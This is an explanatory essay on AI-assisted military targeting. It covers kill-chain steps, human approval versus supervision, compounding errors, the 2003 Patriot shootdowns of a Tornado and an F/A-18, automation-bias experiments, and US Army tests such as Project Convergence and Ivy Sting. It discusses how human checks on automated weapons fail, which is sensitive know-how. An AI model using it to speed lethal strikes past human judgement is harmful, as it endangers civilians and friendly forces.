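# AI management of military sensor-to-shooter systems across a theatre of war

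## What a sensor-to-shooter system is and what AI would manage

A sensor-to-shooter system combines sensors, networks, software, people and weapons to detect targets and strike them. The sensor may be a satellite, a radar, a drone's camera or a soldier with binoculars. The shooter may be an aircraft, a ship or an artillery battery far out of sight of its target. People or machines have to work out what the sensor has detected, where the object is now, whether the law permits an attack, which weapon can reach it in time and, afterwards, whether the weapon hit. Eshel's *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* ties this process closely to intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the systems that find, identify and follow possible targets.

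Armed forces have automated parts of this work for decades. Recent software automates much more of it, labelling vehicles in video, merging reports from many sensors, ranking targets and proposing weapons for them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes a US platform that does all four and that American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. It is harder to judge how much such software could manage across a whole theatre of war, the region under one senior command, because the same sensors and weapons have to cover thousands of possible targets.

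The ambition goes back to the Vietnam War. From 1968 the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White, in which aircraft dropped seismic and acoustic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts estimated the path of truck convoys and directed bombers towards them. The Air Force reported so many destroyed trucks that intelligence analysts in Washington heavily discounted the figures. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Assault Breaker, a project to attack Soviet armour far behind the front. An airborne radar would follow moving columns and guide missiles that released smaller homing munitions above them. Soviet officers, above all Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, took such projects very seriously. Soviet theorists wrote of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors, automated command posts and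 long-range precision weapons were linked closely enough to hit a target soon after finding it.

### One target through the cycle

US doctrine divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the targeting cycle or the kill chain. It matters most for unscheduled targets. Planners can arrange strikes on bridges and bunkers days ahead, through a 72-hour air tasking cycle (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). But a truck-mounted rocket launcher that drives out of a wood to fire at a base will be gone before that cycle ends.

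To find the launcher, a headquarters needs a detection and a reason to think it matters. The US military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses the term "emerging target" for a detection that merits a closer look. Staff may then pursue it at once, pass it to the slower planning process, keep watching it, discard it or add it to the list of things that forces must not strike. Image analysts and radar operators traditionally searched for targets, but there are far too few of them. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's imagery. Automatic target recognition, software that labels objects such as vehicles in images or other sensor data, can search the data first and leave analysts a shorter list to check. People still have to choose where to look, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication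 3-60, Targeting* warns commanders against sending out sensors with no idea of what they might collect.

The fix step requires the target's identity, a position accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. Analysts used to get these by turning more sensors on the spot and comparing the results. Data fusion software now combines the reports into one estimate of what is where, but it is limited to the reports it receives. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), field artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha gives the example of the US Army's Q-53 radar, which detects incoming rounds and calculates almost instantly where they came from. The radar provides the firing point at one moment, but no information about what stands around that point or whether the launcher is still there.

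Once a drone has gone to look, operators have to keep some sensor on the launcher as it moves, passing the track from one camera or radar to the next, traditionally by radio or chat message. Software can predict the launcher's path and cue the next sensor. If every sensor loses the launcher, *JP 3-60* sends the staff back to the fix step, and possibly to the beginning. The U.S. Air Force also describes analysts using recorded data to trace a target back to the base it came from.

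In the step confusingly named "target", someone decides whether and how to attack. This requires different data: which batteries and aircraft are free, what ammunition they hold, who is flying overhead, what the rules of engagement permit, and which civilians are nearby. In an air operations centre, the combat operations staff first validate the target by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law. They estimate what a given weapon would do to the target and what else it would damage. They clear the airspace, then seek approval. According to the U.S. Air Force, the target step can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements. Software can already compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. This is a small case of weapon–target assignment, the mathematical problem of deciding which weapon to use against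 which target. Another program, ASTARTE, predicts who will be using the airspace.

Engaging a target means getting an order to the shooter, who must receive and understand it. Staff once relayed target data by voice or retyped it into another machine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven can send fire orders directly to the Army's artillery control system once a person has approved them. Under *JP 3-60*, identification continues before and during the engagement, in case something changes. After the engagement, sensors observe the target again and analysts make a battle damage assessment, judging what the weapon hit and with what effect. Software can compare images from before and after, and gather the reports in one place. This would be a real improvement because units often delay or skip the assessment, as Ezekannagha notes.

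Her timings show why armies want the software. If the enemy launcher is 50 kilometres from the rockets fired at it, their flight takes about a minute. Validation, airspace clearance, approval and transmission take another one to two minutes at best. A strike that takes three minutes will hit an empty field if the launcher's crew drives off after two. The army can't shorten the flight or control when the crew leaves, so it has to save time in how people handle data and orders and pass them on.

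### What a theatre adds

A single armed drone with a good camera can carry out nearly the whole cycle by itself. A theatre command's ISTAR consists of imaging satellites, radar aircraft, drones, ground radars, intercepted signals and reports from human sources, owned by different services and intelligence agencies. Drone video may arrive within seconds, a satellite image after hours and an agent's report after days. The data also come in different formats and have different security classifications, which determine who may see them. According to CSIS, the Maven installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

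People have usually joined sensors to shooters by hand. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read several displays and retype what they find into another system. Replacing this manual work with software is technically difficult.

All reports must use the same reference for time and position. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in a minute, so two sensors whose clocks differ by a minute will place it in two different positions. Software must also decide which reports describe the same object. If two drones can each locate a vehicle only to within 50 metres, and their reports are 60 metres apart, there may be one launcher or two. Software that mistakes two launchers for one will miss a threat, while counting one launcher as two can send a missile at empty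 ground or at something that isn't a launcher. Programs handle this by predicting where each known object should be at the time of the next report and matching the report to the best candidate. This works well on an open road but badly in a crowded town, where vehicles cross paths, stop and disappear under bridges.

A record should also carry the time of the observation behind it, which may be much earlier than when somebody last opened or copied the file. A moving launcher's position is useful for about a minute. A building stays in place for decades, but its use can change in a week, and its map symbol looks as current on the screen as a live track. Target vetting, the review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, depends on someone being able to see when the observation was made.

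All of this travels over links that an enemy will attack. Eshel singles out satellite links as vulnerable to jamming and congestion, and considers mesh networks, where each radio can pass messages along by several routes, more resilient. Eshel also concludes that forces must be able to fight when cut off from the network, which means that units must hold some data, software and authority themselves. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reviewed two US Army programmes meant to make the service's battlefield command networks more adaptive and survivable.

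The organisational obstacles look at least as hard to overcome. The US effort to connect sensors and weapons across services and allies, CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control), began with the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO found regional commands building largely separate systems, and officials who knew of nobody working to fix excessive classification. In military planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see access to data as the main obstacle, ahead of writing the software, because much of what a program would need is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own way. A theatre-wide AI manager could therefore use only data whose owners had given it access.

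### Automating, managing and authorising

AI "running the kill chain" can mean any of three things. Software may automate a step, such as labelling the launcher in a video frame. It may manage the cycle, a much bigger job that includes choosing which drone to divert, which of forty targets to strike first, which missiles to hold back for tomorrow, and what to do when a track breaks. Or it may authorise force. A system can do much of the first two without doing any of the third. Most of the software in service is decision support, which ranks, recommends or plans and leaves the decision to a person.

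Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debate about military AI goes wrong when it ignores the differences between kinds of system. They distinguish programs that process intelligence, programs that recommend targets, "last mile" guidance for weapons that lose contact with their operators, and weapons that act alone throughout an engagement. An objection to one may not apply to another. A drone that keeps homing on a tank after jamming has cut its link acts without a person, but a person chose the tank. A program that ranks targets controls no weapon, but it may have more influence over who dies because it determines which targets people look at.

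The degree of human control over strikes varies. Under human approval, often called a human "in the loop", no strike happens until a person authorises it. Under human supervision, a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted or unsure, a supervised weapon fires, whereas one that needs approval does not. The US Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had a supervised mode since the 1980s, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out. Once operators switch it on, the systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Under full autonomy, nobody can intervene after activation. An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as one that selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. This definition includes supervised weapons, and governments still disagree about its exact scope.

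The rank and role of the person in the loop also vary. The U.S. Air Force recommends giving authority over fast-moving targets to whichever command post has the best information and direct contact with the shooter. That can mean a staff officer or an aircrew, but some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. An officer with fifteen seconds and one picture can approve a strike without being able to judge it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely.

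The law of armed conflict largely determines what the person is supposed to judge. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, gives the standard statement of three duties. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its military doctrine also includes these duties. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

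Applying distinction to the launcher means determining whether the object in the image is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes. Software can help with that, and it can also estimate how many people a given warhead would kill in the farmhouse next door. But deciding whether that number is excessive requires weighing lives against military gain, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. *JP 3-60* treats the damage estimate as an input to the commander's judgement, and rules out deciding by a numerical process alone where civilians are at risk. Precaution may mean waiting four minutes until the launcher has left the village. A program built to minimise the time to strike would count those minutes as a loss unless somebody had programmed it otherwise.

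### How errors accumulate

Long chains of fairly reliable steps can be surprisingly unreliable. Suppose that five steps have to go right before a weapon lands properly, that each goes right 95% of the time, and that a mistake in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five go right is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.774

That is about 77%. Out of 1,000 launchers, about 226 would be affected by at least one mistake. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not any army's measured error rates, but they show why a good score for one component, such as an image classifier, is poor evidence about the whole system. The mistakes also differ in their consequences. If the software overlooks a launcher, no strike follows, but if it labels a bus as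 a launcher, the result may be a strike on the bus.

The assumption that the steps fail independently is weak, because they share sensors, maps and databases, and one fault can spoil several of them together. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts how American soldiers working with Maven noticed its recognition algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. Bad weather such as cloud would also blur the image an analyst needs to confirm the algorithm's label. An outdated record of a building can corrupt the identification, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review, each of which will then appear to support the others.

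Shared causes weaken the checking but do not necessarily lower the 77%. The chain would be right 95% of the time if all the mistakes fell on the same 5% of targets, and 75% of the time if they never coincided. The straight multiplication ignores the chance that later steps will catch earlier mistakes. Validation can reject a target, staff can look again when a track breaks, and a pilot can see children in the road. If a reviewer catches half of the 226 faulty cases, 113 remain. A second, equally good reviewer working from different evidence would reduce that to about 57. But if the second reviewer consults the same stale database as the first, the second review may catch nothing, and all 113 faulty strikes would go ahead with both reviewers' approval. Every check also takes time, and the launcher's crew may need only two minutes.

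## Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003 and the limits of human supervision

Since the 1980s, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, and some of the most instructive evidence on how well such supervision works comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot missile batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, although both times the crew on duty had the power to prevent the shot.

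### What the crew could see and stop

A Patriot battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer classifies each object by how it flies and by other signs, such as whether it responds to a friend-or-foe signal. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen. They can question it using outside information, if they have any.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two modes for operating Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement (human approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (human supervision). In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, complains mainly that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can steer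 the software's reasoning partway through.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded air where many tracks are ambiguous, and the Army at first told units not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because an operator could not keep up with each step of a ballistic missile engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper, without success.

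### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found that a US Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

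The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and was so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Friend-or-foe identification should have corrected the mistake. A device on the aircraft replies automatically to a radio query. Coalition aircraft could reply in an encrypted mode, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the equipment had a fault. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit. Aircraft whose identification had failed had a procedure to follow, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed. The battery could not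 try Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes, although without power the device might not have replied in that mode either.

The battery also knew little about who else was flying. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The aircraft was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not taken account of where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found the same isolation across the force, where a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis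 ships did not reliably exchange tracks or work out which tracks referred to the same object.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave little attention to recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted within their procedures and rules of engagement.

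According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched this Patriot missile themselves. Requiring human approval would therefore have made little difference unless the crew had grounds to refuse. They did check for a reply to the friend-or-foe query, but the software already counted a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so their check relied on the same missing signal.

### The F/A-18

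After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby to add a check before any further missile was fired. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to be prepared and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, making a launcher ready was the same as ordering it to fire. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find its target at the end of the flight and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no missile to find, and the seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

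An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Commanders had added a human step to prevent another accident, but the people carrying it out could not clearly see what the software would do next.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

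Both accidents look less surprising given how far friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1, though its own figures of 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days give about 4,560 to 1.

Suppose that the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and never overlooks a real one. At the Board's ratio:

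4,000 × 1/1,000 = 4 false alarms for each real missile

chance that an alarm is real = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

The software correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft, but four in five of its alarms are false. An operator who knows only the first figure will trust the alarms far too much.

In practice the batteries did much better than this. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But there were so few real missiles that two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Sorties are also a rough unit, because some aircraft flew nowhere near a Patriot and others passed several of the 60 or so batteries. The Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, which would make the error rate per observation even lower.

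The ratio of false to real alarms is very different in a heavy missile attack. If 100 missiles arrive while 100 friendly aircraft are flying, the same software produces an average of 0.1 false alarms for 100 real ones. Almost every alarm is then genuine, and a crew that hesitates will let missiles through. The Board observed that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and crews trained to trust the software, would suit such an attack. In Iraq, the same software's labels deserved much less trust.

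For nine alarms in ten to be real at a ratio of 4,000 to 1, the software and crew together can have a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 36,000. If the software's rate is 1 in 1,000, the crew must reject 35 of every 36 false alarms without rejecting any real missiles.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias would make that standard very hard to reach. Researchers have looked for it in several kinds of targeting task, and their results conflict more than is often assumed.

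Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries ten pictures of aircraft each and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. They were told the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, but it was right or wrong at random. With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

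However, participants who changed their answers were not necessarily misled. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on a question with two options, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often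 when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, but this information made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the civilians. This would be a serious problem in an air-defence crew, but the figure is doubtful. According to the paper, it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice, and the paper's total is 516. That total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who was right from the start had no answer to change.

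Other experiments have found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in a laboratory study of 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an online study of 423. Accuracy in those cases fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

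These participants were civilians, and the researchers did not intend the task to resemble real target identification. The participants' inability to check their answers may matter more. The symbol had disappeared, they were unsure what they had seen, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Those who changed their first answer had been less confident in it than those who kept it. The West Point cadets had distinguishing features to look for and, in the easier rounds, a picture that showed those features. In this respect the Patriot crew in Kuwait were closer to Holbrook's participants, since their best available check had already failed.

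Professional expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport for a diversion, and in one scenario the AI recommended Hanover, which had a traffic problem. Six of the eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic. So did four of the eight whose display only highlighted relevant conditions, without recommending an airport, and one of the eight who had no AI support. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

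The largest recent study with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests the opposite. Researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, meaning that participants distrusted the software's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), which appears to describe the same research, adds that participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software rather than a human intelligence officer. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, but they warn against relying too heavily on one study.

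This is good evidence that soldiers will not approve whatever a screen shows them. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because a lower approval rate is an improvement only if the rejected strikes were bad ones. A persuasive explanation can also raise approval of a mistaken recommendation. And a survey participant has more time to read than an officer working through a queue of targets, which is why people argue about how long reviewers had in Gaza.

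Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma with no correct answer, in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The cadets were easily swayed, and the human adviser changed their judgements about as often as the robot did.

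### Training as a remedy

The West Point result is encouraging about training, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in that they all attended one American academy, took the test three years later, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with the civilians' 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

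Patriot crews in 2003 had drilled extensively, and Hawley thinks the drills were part of the problem. Training and examinations emphasized carrying out fixed procedures far more than critical thinking. The Army later added scenarios like the 2003 accidents and taught trainees how to question a classification, but it did not make the courses much longer, and its personnel rules still moved operators on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

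Boredom also makes supervision difficult. The general commanding the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a system that nearly always works and then stepping in at the right moment. More reliable software can make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

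*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate mistakes in an AI system's output during exercises to see whether operators notice. If several operators miss the same kind of mistake, the unit can change its procedure, for instance by requiring a checklist. The drills would at least give crews practice at catching mistakes they otherwise almost never see, and show commanders roughly how many false alarms their crews catch. But the military version is still a hypothetical example, and drills would not fix equipment problems such as a missing radio link.

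### Speed, and the USS *Vincennes*

Defenders of automatic fire have a strong case, much of which Hawley accepts. Ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step, and a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. Operators who trust the software too little can also lose the battle.

People also misidentify targets when no machine has misled them. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. During the 2003 war, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

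The *Vincennes* case shows that leaving the final decision to a person can make it worse. It does not follow that the software should have decided instead. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines the *Vincennes* together with the Patriot accidents and traces such disasters to how the military buys and develops software. On that view, if a frightened crew fails to take in a correct reading, the system's design is partly at fault.

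Some safeguards add no delay at the moment of firing. The Defense Science Board wanted reliable friend-or-foe identification, better sharing of tracks and safe corridors for returning aircraft, along with more operator control over major actions. A corridor reduces the number of friendly aircraft that a battery could mistake for missiles. It depends on the theatre command knowing where its aircraft and batteries are, and on the batteries receiving the plan.

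After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley judged that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

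## Project Convergence and the matching of weapons to targets

A Patriot battery fires only its own missiles, so its crew mainly has to decide whether to shoot. An army division may be able to attack the same target with howitzers, rockets, mortars or drones, and has to choose among them while it still has other targets to deal with. In 2020 the US Army began testing software that recommends which weapon to use, in a series of experiments called Project Convergence.

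### From a satellite to a cannon

The first exercise ran for six weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and brought together 34 new technologies. Journalists watched the live-fire finale on 23 September. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement from start to finish. Satellites in low orbit took images of the range and sent them to a ground station in Washington state, which stood in for the Army's planned TITAN station. A program there called Prometheus fused the data and identified targets, which then appeared automatically on a map of friendly and enemy forces.

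A second program, FIRESTORM, ran inside that display. It compared the available weapons, accounting for terrain, distance and the number of other threats, and recommended a prototype long-range howitzer. Operators approved the choice with a few clicks, and the gun fired at a target 40 kilometres away. FIRESTORM also kept several units from accidentally firing at the same target, a job staff would otherwise have had to do by phone.

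The people giving approval had to check whether Prometheus had found a real target and whether FIRESTORM had picked a sensible weapon. To confirm a target, operators sometimes sent a drone to take another look. An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, but the article gives no error rate. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, said that the technology to remove the human already existed but that the Army would not use it that way.

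Other engagements relied less on the network. A Gray Eagle drone carried software called Dead Center that identified a target without sending raw video to a command post for analysis. Processing the video on the drone makes the chain less vulnerable to jamming, but a reviewer who receives only a label and a position has less to check.

### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

The Army said it had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. According to C4ISRNET, this meant the time from collecting the sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage, which depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, used a later end point. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, published before the finale, he spoke of "some success" in getting from detection to artillery fire in less than 20 seconds. Neither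 measure includes the shell's flight or the check on what it hit.

Even so, cutting the time before firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds would matter a great deal. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, but only about 220 metres in 20 seconds. If the rockets then take a minute to arrive, as in Ezekannagha's example, the whole strike takes 80 seconds instead of 21 minutes. The time before firing is 60 times shorter, but the strike as a whole is only about 16 times faster, which is still fast enough to catch a crew that drives off after two minutes.

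It also leaves very little time for judgement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. If the whole process takes 20 seconds, the person approving the strike has only part of that, because sending the data and running the software also take time.

The conditions in Arizona were favourable. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* describes a plan for final demonstrations with two sensors, two shooters and two targets. Software engineers rewrote code on site as problems appeared. Murray called the equipment "very immature technologies" and warned that in a real war an enemy would attack the links, leaving much less bandwidth. Ezekannagha more recently estimated that the steps between detection and firing still take one to two minutes at best, so the exercise had probably simplified some of that work or settled it in advance.

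Even then, some attacks failed. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* describes how one Gray Eagle passed target data to another, which tried to hit the target with a small guided bomb, but the link failed and the target survived. In another case, the video showed a weapon firing and the target still standing. Coffman called the target-recognition software "brittle" and said it needed more training, including on moving vehicles over rough terrain. Roque, in *Lessons learned*, writes that the Army seemed to have achieved its 20-second goal, but that after several misfires people at the base began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. Twenty seconds is therefore best understood as the time the chain could achieve when every part worked.

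### Ivy Sting and the return to the desert

By January 2023 the Army intended FIRESTORM to match weapons to targets for brigades and smaller units, and other software to do so at higher levels, according to Graham (2023), in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*. The Army has since made a broader project, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), one of its top priorities. NGC2 puts the data that artillery, logistics and airspace staff used to keep in separate systems into one shared layer that many applications can use. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested a prototype from a team led by the defence company Anduril in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting.

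In Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025, an observer on a hill sent a digital request and one gun fired one round. Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that an Army memo from the same month rated the prototype "very high risk" because of basic security faults. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also criticised a rush to add capabilities without proper oversight. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated state of the project. Such faults are particularly serious in a shared data layer, because an intruder who altered one record could feed false data to every application that used it.

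Ivy Sting 2, in November, added a drone and two more guns. The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing, explains that the division had spent a week training image-recognition models on the wrecked vehicles used as targets on its range. When a model labelled one of them as a tank, the label generated a fire mission. A person still looked at the video before anyone decided to fire. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the models made the process faster but that he had no measurement of how much. The models were also looking for a single target whose location the soldiers roughly knew.

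ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) describes an intermediate step, in which another application took the "tank" label and designated the target as hostile. This is harmless on a firing range, because every tank there is a target. In Ukraine, both armies use the T-72, the tank the software had learned to recognise, so its shape doesn't show which side the crew is on.

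Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the project, argued at the briefing that even false detections save time, because soldiers can quickly reject them instead of searching everywhere themselves. That is plausible when the false detection is an empty wreck on an open range. But soldiers can correct only the mistakes they see, and if the model fails to detect a tank while nobody else is searching, no one will notice the error.

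In December the division tried a much harder artillery test. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new program, the Artillery Execution Suite, was supposed to calculate the fire missions but could not handle some of them. One soldier called the result an "admin shoot", meaning an exercise that satisfies a requirement without being realistic. The program also depended on weather data from a system more than 15 years old that was hard to connect securely. Ellis pointed out that the developers had not planned to finish that code until January. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives.

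An officer at the same exercise said that the work had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". The Washington Times reports that it used to take up to 20 minutes, which covered making sure that the airspace, the soldiers on the ground and the weapon were ready. The 2020 claim sounds similar, but it measured time from when a sensor collected the data. Neither figure comes with an average, a range or the share of missions that failed, so we cannot tell from them how much the Army improved in five years.

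An Army evaluation of an early 2026 trial, cited by GAO, found the communications resilient but noted that the trial had not stressed them to their fullest capacity. The Army made conditions harder in May at an exercise called Ivy Mass, where a dedicated team attacked the division's networks with hacking and electronic warfare (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*).

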